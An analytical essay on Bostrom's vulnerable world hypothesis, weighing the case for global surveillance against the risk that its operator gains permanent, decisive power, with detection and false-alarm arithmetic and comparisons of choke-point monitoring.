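# Global monitoring infrastructure and the risk of centralized control

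## The argument for watching everyone and the danger it creates

Global monitoring infrastructure consists of systems for observing dangerous activity anywhere in the world. Parts of it already exist. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material, and satellites photograph missile bases. Proposals would extend monitoring to biological laboratories, large computing centres and, in the most extreme case, every person on Earth. Supporters fear that destructive technology will become so cheap that governments can no longer wait for an attack and punish it afterwards. Opponents fear that the operator, which could be a state, an international body, a company or an automated system, could use the same monitoring to uncover every plot against itself.

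The case for such monitoring is strongest in an offense-dominant world, where attacking is so much easier than defending that safety depends on stopping attacks before they start. Nuclear weapons already come close to creating such a world. No city can defend itself against a nuclear bomb, and cities have survived since 1945 largely because few governments can build one and those few fear retaliation. If either condition failed, someone would have to catch attackers beforehand, which requires knowing what they are doing. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, develops this argument in detail.

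### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He could not have known then that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. So Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

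If Szilard asks his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuades Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the government shuts every university physics department in the country, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess right. Physicists abroad would discover it on their own. Seizing the ingredients would also fail, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Soon nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious are destroying cities, and governments respond with on-the-spot executions for possession, paid informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build a bomb any more.

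In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs something like US$50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Bombs have stayed out of private hands because of the fissile material they require, not the price of energy. Governments control the material's distribution, and by a lucky accident of physics, nobody knows an easy way to make it.

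### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity has no way to put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one. In its exact form, it says that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

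- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception good enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
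- Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states has the usual human spread of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to find the point at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thought that people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

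He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, the idea that civilization-ending capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to turn up even if policing and governance stay as they are. He suspects that many technologists assume it without arguing for it. To show how a danger could lie hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible until a chemist learned how to start one that might consume everything in its path. (He says he did only basic sanity checks on the chemistry.) Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way, so how much weight to give each is a matter of judgement about what may remain to be discovered.

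### Individuals and states

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, two of which provide most of the argument for monitoring. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In the main example, easy nukes, hundreds of people acting separately each destroy a city, and together they ruin civilization. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this kind of vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities probably survive, and the technology may not be a civilizational vulnerability. If the same year's work produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, it is one, because only one team has to succeed.

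In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, even if they are not unusually malicious. During the Cold War, submarines that an enemy could not find let both superpowers strike back after an attack, which made striking first much less tempting. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear blast destroys other warheads across a wide radius, and neither side can detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would survive more or less intact and the other would be destroyed, so two governments that both preferred peace could go to war out of fear of each other.

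(In a Type-2b vulnerability a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident. Surveillance is less central to both.)

The two main types of threat call for different remedies. Punishment can't deter Type-1 threats, because they come from the "apocalyptic residual", people who by definition would cause mass destruction even if they were punished for it. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* grants that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom still finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, though he offers no data for the figure. At today's population that would be over 8,000 people, which is enough for a catastrophe if each can destroy a city.

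Reducing the number of willing destroyers would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many of them a future black ball would require, and the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Halving their number is a shift of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, that shift lowers the chance that enough destroyers exist by roughly 0.30/4 = 7.5 percentage points. (Four is only an illustration; Bostrom's own guess is a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent.) The remaining option is preventive policing, by which he means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

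Policing of that kind does not prevent a safe first strike (the Type-2a threat), because there the states themselves are the danger. It could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Type-2a threats call for global governance, meaning an authority that can forbid any state from using the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, Bostrom suggests that this authority could order all weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or keep a nuclear arsenal of its own as a buffer against cheating.

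If one malicious release of a pathogen anywhere can kill billions, a single country without adequate controls endangers everyone. Bostrom therefore concludes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control, or some other way to prevent misuse with nearly perfect reliability. By this reasoning, a well-run democracy that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Making it comply would require a power above states, so the argument for domestic policing is also an argument for such a power.

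### The High-tech Panopticon

The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon extends the idea to whole populations. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a name he made deliberately Orwellian, around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, a vast office complex open around the clock, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

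The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. A wearer who carries on after repeated warnings faces arrest or some other penalty. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encrypting messages doesn't hide them, because the cameras capture whatever the wearer types and reads.

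The design has safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, and both machines and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. These safeguards protect people from a prying or corrupt officer, but not from superiors who order officers to enforce a new list of forbidden activities. In a note, Bostrom mentions a variation that comes closer to addressing that problem. The system would send each suspicious clip, anonymized, to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least 10 of them voted to investigate. Somebody would still have to choose what the software flags, and it is hard to say how many innocent people it would flag.

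Bostrom writes that if a year's monitoring of one person fell to around US$140, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That requires world GDP per head to exceed US$14,000. When he published, it was roughly US$11,000 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2 per cent of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, it was above US$17,000, which puts the cost at about 0.8 per cent. Growth and inflation have since raised the market-rate figure towards US$14,000. Neither measure is obviously right, since cameras trade at world prices and officers earn local wages. The US$140 is also a supposition about future prices, not an estimate of what tags, data centres and officers would cost, and that uncertainty probably matters more than the choice of GDP measure. Bostrom adds that at such a price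 the system might pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement.

### What Bostrom claims and what he warns of

Bostrom's argument is easily read as a plan, but how far he endorses these measures is disputed. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the argument as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose suggested measures grow more severe only in proportion to the threat. Another critic of Bostrom, in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, conceded to a reader that some of the piece's wording had been sloppy and that Bostrom was arguing "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations could outweigh his reasons.

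Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, for stronger surveillance and stronger global governance. He takes the strength of this reason to be roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His defenders are right that he gives no overall verdict. He also says that he will write "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well, and he asks readers not to infer that he thinks them weak.

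But Hobson and Corry's sharper complaint is about who gets to speak for humanity, and it still applies after the correction. They worry that emergency measures in humanity's name would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Bostrom allows for this possibility. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. The hypothesis gives a reason to want this capacity to exist, but no reason to prefer one holder over another.

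Bostrom warns that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use them to reach into every part of life. Global governance would create a world order with a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Even a system kept in reserve would carry some of this danger, which he hopes might be reduced by "structured transparency", an arrangement in which each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires. In a note, he adds that if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers, the risk of revolt and economic collapse would no longer deter rulers from killing large parts of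 their own populations. He counts this as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability, so a tool for stabilizing one vulnerability might create another, although in many such scenarios the rulers would also have less to gain from killing.

Ćirković expects creeping surveillance to produce creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual that the surveillance was supposed to contain. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is believable, but his main illustration is fictional and he doesn't quantify the effect. The logarithmic reasoning above also weakens his argument. On the same assumptions, doubling the residual would add only about 7.5 percentage points to the risk, and a tenfold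 increase would add 25.

### Singletons and lock-in

Bostrom had already named the political form such a system might take. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. All of them could solve global coordination problems, including arms races, which is why someone worried about black balls might want one.

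The drawback is that a singleton has no outsiders to correct it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology gradually enters, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. Bostrom notes that none of this would happen in a bad singleton. He adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging.

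Writers on the long-term future call that permanence lock-in. *What is lock in* reproduces a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The same page cites the physicist Jess Riedel, who says that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) forms a singleton and its values do not change, those values are locked in. Either can exist without the other. A world republic with free elections would be a singleton whose citizens could change its course, and a bad arrangement among several powers might last for centuries because none of them dared to change it. Here the term applies to institutions as well as values, and in particular to the case where nobody can remove the operator any longer.

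### The argument in four premises

Bostrom supplies most of the materials for the following argument, though he does not set it out in this form.

1. In an offense-dominant world, safety needs pervasive monitoring.
2. Monitoring keeps people safe only if it is joined to the means to act on what it finds.
3. Whoever holds both has decisive power, meaning the ability to impose one's will on all others within a domain, with no one left who can stop or remove the holder.
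4. Decisive power tends to become permanent.

If all four hold, a world that builds this system to stop a few people from destroying everyone will tend to end up permanently under one operator, with a few people in charge of everyone else.

Someone who accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis can still doubt that pervasive monitoring is necessary. Where a dangerous activity depends on something scarce, inspectors can monitor that resource instead of people. Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine, though he thinks such measures cover only some of the possible black balls. Ćirković would map the space of possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the dangerous regions. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions whether technological development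 has to continue at all. Bostrom answers that a general halt would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere, which is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe.

The link between watching and acting is much harder to deny, because an observer who could not intervene could only record an attack. This is why the Panopticon includes response units and why the imagined global authority may keep nuclear weapons. Nielsen remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He notes that Apple has no power of life and death over him. If that is a large part of the explanation, information is most dangerous when its holder can also use force.

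The step to decisive power is the biggest of the four. Arresting a lone bomb-maker takes a few officers, while overcoming a nuclear-armed state takes far more, so an operator could be supreme at home and remain one power among several abroad. The rule that no state may be exempt closes much of that gap, since an authority able to enforce it must be able to overcome any government that refuses. Nielsen also thinks that surveillance is "much more naturally a monopoly" than computation is. He counts this in its favour, as part of a hopeful case for a kind of surveillance that would protect liberty, but an aspiring ruler would want such a monopoly too. However, the premise is about whoever holds both the power to watch and the power to act, and the case for monitoring doesn't require the bodies that hold these powers to answer to the same people.

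History supports those who doubt that such control could be permanent. Rulers die, and their successors reinterpret what they left behind. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains how AGI might remove both limits. Digital minds don't age, and exact copies could carry the same values forward indefinitely. They could also settle what a founding document means, as if the framers of the United States Constitution were still alive to rule on every dispute over its text. An operator without digital minds would still face succession disputes and ambitious subordinates, although it would be unusually able to detect them early.

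## How much monitoring an offense-dominant world would need

The first premise is that safety in an offense-dominant world needs pervasive monitoring. "Pervasive" could mean inspectors in a few hundred factories or a camera worn by every person, and how dangerous a single operator would be depends heavily on which it is. Bostrom lists three factors that determine whether police could stop people from using a destructive technology: how long an attacker needs to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether they differ from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The number of people able to carry out the attack matters just as much.

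### What makes a plot easy or hard to catch

Bostrom expects that some black balls would be hard to use at first. For several years, perhaps only bioscientists in one type of laboratory could manage it, and closer screening of applicants to those laboratories would then remove a good part of the risk. Suppose 100,000 people had the skill and one in a million of them wanted to cause mass destruction. The expected number of attackers would be 0.1. If the method became simple enough for anyone, the same proportion would give 8,000. (Skill and malice may not be independent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained scientists.)

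The longer a plot takes to prepare, the more chances the police have to notice it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a plot in any given week, a year-long plot escapes notice with probability 0.9⁵², or about 0.4 per cent, while at least 90 per cent of plots that take an afternoon would go ahead. This calculation assumes that the chance of detection each week is independent of earlier weeks, which favours the police, because someone who hid well one month will probably hide well the next. Even on this assumption, about 33 out of 8,000 year-long plots would succeed.

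Having more time to stop an attack helps only if the preparations are visible. A plant that enriches uranium needs buildings, power and specialized equipment, whereas someone making a weapon at a kitchen sink needs none of these. A visible act is also a useful warning only if few people do it for innocent reasons. A camera that records every purchase of batteries would record the plotter's purchase too, but nothing would distinguish it from millions of others.

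### Eight thousand attackers

In the hardest case the method is easy, the materials are everywhere and preparation looks like ordinary life. Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, applied to 8 billion people, gives N = 8,000 would-be attackers. If the system stops a fraction c of them, the expected number of successes is N(1 − c). Keeping this below one requires

c > 1 − 1/8,000 = 99.9875 per cent.

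Out of 8,000 attackers, a system that stops 99 per cent lets 80 through, and one that stops 99.9 per cent lets 8 through. Even if only one got through on average, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one attack would succeed, assuming that attacks succeed or fail independently. To get that chance down to 1 per cent, the system would have to stop about 99.9999 per cent of attackers.

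A target this strict suits a pathogen that can kill billions from one release. With easy nukes, devastation would take hundreds of successful attacks. The limit might then be 200 destroyed cities, and stopping 97.5 per cent of attackers would be enough to stay within it. No government would announce a goal that allowed such losses, but a monitoring system that can miss 200 attackers can be far cruder than one that must catch them all.

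The fraction c has to account for every possible failure. The attacker must be under observation, the software must notice the preparations, and officers must arrive in time, so each of these steps has to work more than 99.9875 per cent of the time. A country of 1 million people contains one attacker on average, so exempting it from monitoring would use up the whole allowance for failures.

The system would also raise false alarms. Almost everyone under observation is innocent, so even a low error rate affects many people. If 0.1 per cent of innocent people trigger an alarm, the system flags 8 million of them, or 1,000 for each real plotter. Bostrom imagines that after a few major cities had been destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio would require an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, and the authorities would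 still be jailing 800,000 innocent people.

All this assumes that the system judges each person once, but the High-tech Panopticon would judge people continuously. Even if it judged them only once a day, with a 0.1 per cent error rate and independent errors, about 31 per cent of innocent people would trigger at least one alarm within a year.

Two notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggest milder policies. The authorities could merely bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need, or make only those on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. The ban would not work if the materials were common household goods. The list would spare most people, but any step that exempts innocent people must also recognize almost every plotter. If the list omits one plotter in 1,000, eight go unwatched. A second round of checks that cleared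 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged would reduce their number from 8 million to 800,000, but if it also cleared one plotter in 1,000, another eight would go free.

With a smaller residual, a few misses would do less damage, but any particular arrest would be harder to justify. If only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 80 attackers, and the system would need to stop 98.75 per cent of them. The same 0.1 per cent error rate would then flag 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

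The operator needs authority to search, question or detain people who have almost certainly done nothing. With 1,000 false alarms for every real one, a flagged person has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of being guilty, and a court that demanded ordinary grounds for suspicion would block nearly every intervention. The operator also has a good reason to keep the criteria secret, since publishing them would help plotters avoid detection. Because about 999 stops in 1,000 would find nothing even if every officer were honest, a stop that finds nothing is hardly evidence of abuse. If someone added a few thousand journalists and opposition organizers to the 8 million, the statistics alone would probably not reveal it. The operator would have this wide discretion even if the system's builders had no bad intentions, because the system is required to miss almost no one in a population that is almost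 entirely innocent.

### Watching a choke point

These numbers are very different if the attacker needs something scarce. Suppose the weapon requires a material held at only 10,000 sites. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors would visit 10 innocent sites and could leave the general population alone. The sites already have licences, accounts and staff who expect inspectors, and a suspected site can usually clear itself by producing its records. Control of the material still has to be very tight, because one theft may be enough for an attack, but the people under suspicion are a small group who chose to work with something dangerous.

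Only some technologies have a choke point of this kind. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others, and two of their variables help identify which technologies have such a choke point.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how much of their development the two uses share, how each side deploys the equipment, and how fast civilian equipment can be converted. *Integration* is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. A monitor must look more closely when distinguishability is low. High integration makes that closer look more intrusive, because inspectors will also see much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

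Long-range rockets illustrate the first variable. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, in large part because Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, and the Soviets rejected the inspections that the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached an agreement.

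Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 armament technologies, some of which changed category over time. Agreements almost always failed in their "dead zone", where technologies are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The pattern is only suggestive, because just five technologies fall there and Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. They also studied agreements between states, where integration matters mainly because inspections expose secrets. For individual attackers, integration instead measures how many innocent users a monitor would have to sort through. With that change, distinguishability and integration give a rough ranking of four cases, from the easiest to monitor to the hardest.

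| Case | Distinguishability | Integration | What a monitor can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Low: the same plants serve power stations and bombs | Low | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, stocks of material |
| Large clusters of AI chips | High for the site, low for the computation | High | Chip factories, sales and data centres |
| DNA synthesis | Low | High in the civilian economy | Providers and machines, while there are few of them |
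| Household materials | Close to none | Complete | People |

**Fissile material** comes first because of its low integration, meaning that a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a state's armed forces. States therefore accept inspectors inside their plants. Inspectors have to go inside because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and satellite pictures of the building can't show which it is making. Fissile material could still become less of a choke point if enrichment gets easier. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because any technique that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a bomb easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

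**Large clusters of AI chips** are only partly suited to monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe leave components such as microprocessors out of their data, but in their conclusion they expect military AI to land in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in the code and the technology will spread through both the armed forces and the economy. A large cluster is easier to monitor than AI in general because it fills whole buildings, uses as much electricity as a small city, and depends on advanced chips that few companies can make. An inspector can therefore find out that a cluster exists and roughly how big it is, but needs much deeper access to learn what it computes. Monitoring the chip supply also works better for the training of a powerful model than for its later use, since a stolen copy can run on far less hardware.

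For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might regulate how others use a technology instead of who possesses it, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many military uses of AI, but waiting for the damage would be intolerable in an offense-dominant world.

**DNA synthesis** is even harder to monitor. Modern biotechnology lies in the dead zone because dangerous agents are microscopic and the equipment is also used in medicine and industry. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement states have reached in that zone, has serious verification problems. Synthesis is narrower than biology as a whole, and if laboratories buy their DNA from a few companies, those companies can check the orders. These checks become less effective once many laboratories own synthesis machines. Controls on dangerous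 pathogens also have gaps. American institutions that handle them must vet their staff, but Bostrom notes that rules differ between countries, so an attacker can look for the weakest, and that they focus on biological samples although information and technology are increasingly the greater danger.

**Household materials** offer no choke point. If the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, no purchase, tool or building distinguishes a plotter from anyone else until the final assembly. A monitor has to watch what people do with their hands, and this is the case where universal surveillance does seem necessary.

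A 2020 forum exchange considered whether there is anything in between. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggested surveillance that would look only for threats above a certain scale. This would usefully limit what the operator may do with the information, but it would hardly reduce how much the system collects, because it must watch everyone to find out which threats are large. One respondent preferred rules like those for US gun dealers, who must keep sales records for at least 20 years, and proposed something similar for synthetic biology, but did not expect this to work as well for cyber weapons, which can be written on any computer. The reply was that such limits work decently for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or even millions.

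More destructive weapons leave less room for leaks, but they don't necessarily require universal surveillance. Nuclear bombs kill far more people than guns, and control over a scarce material has so far kept them out of private hands. The scope of monitoring depends on whether a weapon requires something rare, and the weapon's potential death toll determines how tightly the monitor must guard it.

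### Faster progress and better defences

Maxwell Tabarrok, another of Bostrom's critics, thinks free societies can protect themselves better by inventing quickly than by submitting to control. He assumes every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered virus. Developing many technologies at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or with it, and developing them faster shortens the wait if the danger comes first.

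He also doubts that governments would steer technology well even if they could foresee its effects. He points out that economists have long known farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because a small, well-organized group benefits. A regulator who can't tell black balls from white ones will hold back antidotes as well as dangers. A ban on laser enrichment would restrict companies that want to make reactor fuel, but a government that wants a bomb would ignore it.

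The criticism of governments is strong, especially when applied to an operator with the discretion described above. The argument about antidotes is weaker. As one of Tabarrok's readers objected, an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may have to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok answers that the antidote must be cheap enough, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 per dose. But if an antidote is by definition cheap and powerful enough to work, the argument depends entirely on the claim that every black ball has one, and he supports that claim mainly by pointing to the great power of technology in general.

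Tabarrok's own figures show that a long run of safe inventions gives little assurance about the future. He estimates that humanity has already made between 220 million and 1 billion inventions. For 1 billion inventions to have had a better than even chance of all being safe, each batch of 100,000 must have had about a 99.993 per cent chance of being safe. He thinks people could be making 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now. At the same rate, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through a single year safely. He treats the rate as an upper limit on how dangerous the average invention could be, and the past record is also consistent with no danger at all.

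A better argument for defence is that it raises the number of attacks civilization can survive, even without an antidote to every danger. Suppose vaccines, masks and filtered air made outbreaks so much less deadly that the world could survive 80 releases of a pathogen. The monitor would then have to stop 99 per cent of the 8,000 attackers instead of 99.9875 per cent. It could set a higher threshold for suspicion and so flag fewer innocent people. Spending on ventilation would therefore reduce the power that anyone needs over the population.

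Bostrom does not dispute this. He recommends monitoring for disease outbreaks, stronger public health systems and better air filters, and he defends *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But he doubts that defence would be enough in cases where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Nuclear explosions may be such a case. Tabarrok suggests buildings that can withstand them, or people living so far apart that each bomb kills few, but neither seems likely to save existing cities. Defence seems much more promising against pathogens, which have to spread from person to person before they can kill billions.

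### Mapping the dangers in advance

Ćirković objects that policing and surveillance deal with a dangerous technology only once it is on the horizon. He thinks it would make more sense to direct technological development itself. He proposes a map of possible technologies that builds on *exploratory engineering*, the attempt to work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. To argue that the task is feasible, he compares it to repairing a car. A good mechanic doesn't know every one of tens of thousands of parts, but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail.

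The mechanic, however, works on a machine that somebody has already designed. Ćirković answers those who think the space of technologies is too complex to map by recalling confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, including John von Neumann's view in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. These predictions show that experts can be too pessimistic about what is possible, but they also show that brilliant people can misjudge the technology they know best, which makes it harder to believe that anyone could reliably map technologies that don't exist yet.

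A good map would itself be dangerous, because readers could use it to find the black balls. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information. Only a few people could therefore be allowed to see the map, and they would decide which research everyone else may do but could not explain their reasons. A partial map could be less dangerous and still useful. It might be enough to know that a line of research is likely to make a scarce ingredient unnecessary, as laser enrichment could partly do.

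Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creates more would-be destroyers, and the false-alarm figures help to judge how serious it would be. If one in 1,000 of the 8 million innocent people flagged became a would-be destroyer, that would add 8,000 attackers and double the residual, and the monitor would then have to stop 99.994 per cent of attackers. But one in 1,000 is a thousand times the rate that Bostrom guesses for the general population. If wrongful suspicion made people only ten times as likely as others to turn to mass destruction, it would add about 70 attackers. The vicious circle therefore looks minor if a false alarm usually means a short, polite conversation, but serious if the police treat suspects brutally or if constant observation embitters people who are never flagged.

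He proposes preventing totalitarianism and deradicalizing the people it has already embittered. He expects this to gain time even if the residual never falls to zero. He offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and concedes in a note that an unlucky enough world might still need something like the High-tech Panopticon.

### What targeted measures leave uncovered

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking key materials in biotechnology, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and making suppliers verify who their customers are. He argues against stopping there because these measures would protect against only some of the possible black balls and the protection might not last.

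Monitoring only choke points can fail. Inspectors at enrichment plants are no help against a weapon made from batteries, and a choke point can disappear when someone invents a substitute. But an offense-dominant world may not need universal monitoring. It does if the weapon requires nothing scarce and no affordable defence can limit the damage. If either condition fails, a narrower system might be enough. Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from weapons that meet both conditions, and the known examples are hypothetical. The worst dangers known today, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, still depend on materials, machines or skills that most people lack.

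## How the power to watch becomes lasting control over people

Suppose a government does face a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, and it builds a system that watches everyone. According to the other three premises, it will need the means to act on what it sees, those means will give it decisive power, and it will tend to keep that power. Yet police everywhere watch people and arrest them, and in many countries the governments they serve still lose elections. Decisive power over a society seems to need four ingredients:

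- information about everyone, including political rivals, judges and the operator's own officials
- authority to define what counts as a violation
- force that acts on alerts, such as police, drones or the ability to freeze a bank account
- safety from removal by voters, courts, soldiers or colleagues

The third premise names only information and force, so it holds only if an operator with those two can acquire the others.

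### An opposition movement inside the system

Imagine that a country has Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and its government has postponed elections for as long as the threat of homemade bombs lasts. An engineer thinks this is wrong. She owns no weapons and wants none, but she would like to find people who agree with her and demand a vote.

Discontented people already have difficulty finding each other under a dictatorship. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) distinguishes two gaps in knowledge. Discontented citizens don't know how many others feel as they do, and the ruler doesn't know what any particular citizen really thinks. The tag around the engineer's neck lets the ruler learn more about what she thinks, while making it harder for her to learn what her colleagues think. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and blandly conventional.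 If her colleagues do, she can find out whether they agree with her only by speaking first, in front of a camera.

Suppose she takes the risk and a few people join her. A movement grows through conversations, and the software could detect any of them. If it detects only 5 per cent, a group that needs 100 conversations stays hidden with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. (Careful members would probably do better, because the chances of detection are not really independent.) A lone bomb-maker who ran the same 5 per cent risk once would go undetected 19 times out of 20. A system far too weak to protect cities could therefore be strong enough to keep an opposition from forming. A government working towards the 99.9875 per cent target would have the means of political control long before it reached the target.

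The operator doesn't have to arrest anyone yet. According to a local official whom Xu interviewed in Sichuan in 2015, China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance network, alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a bus, train or plane ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. The police then send officers to stop the journey. In the engineer's country, a similar alert could get a room booking cancelled or her most energetic colleague posted far away. Hardly anyone outside the group would hear about it.

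If the group persists, the government needs something to charge its members with. It could make unauthorized political meetings a violation and add them to what the software looks for. Bostrom mentions a broader possibility: frightened states might lock up anyone for whom unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. An angry person with technical training could easily fit such indicators, and she couldn't prove that she would never make the attempt.

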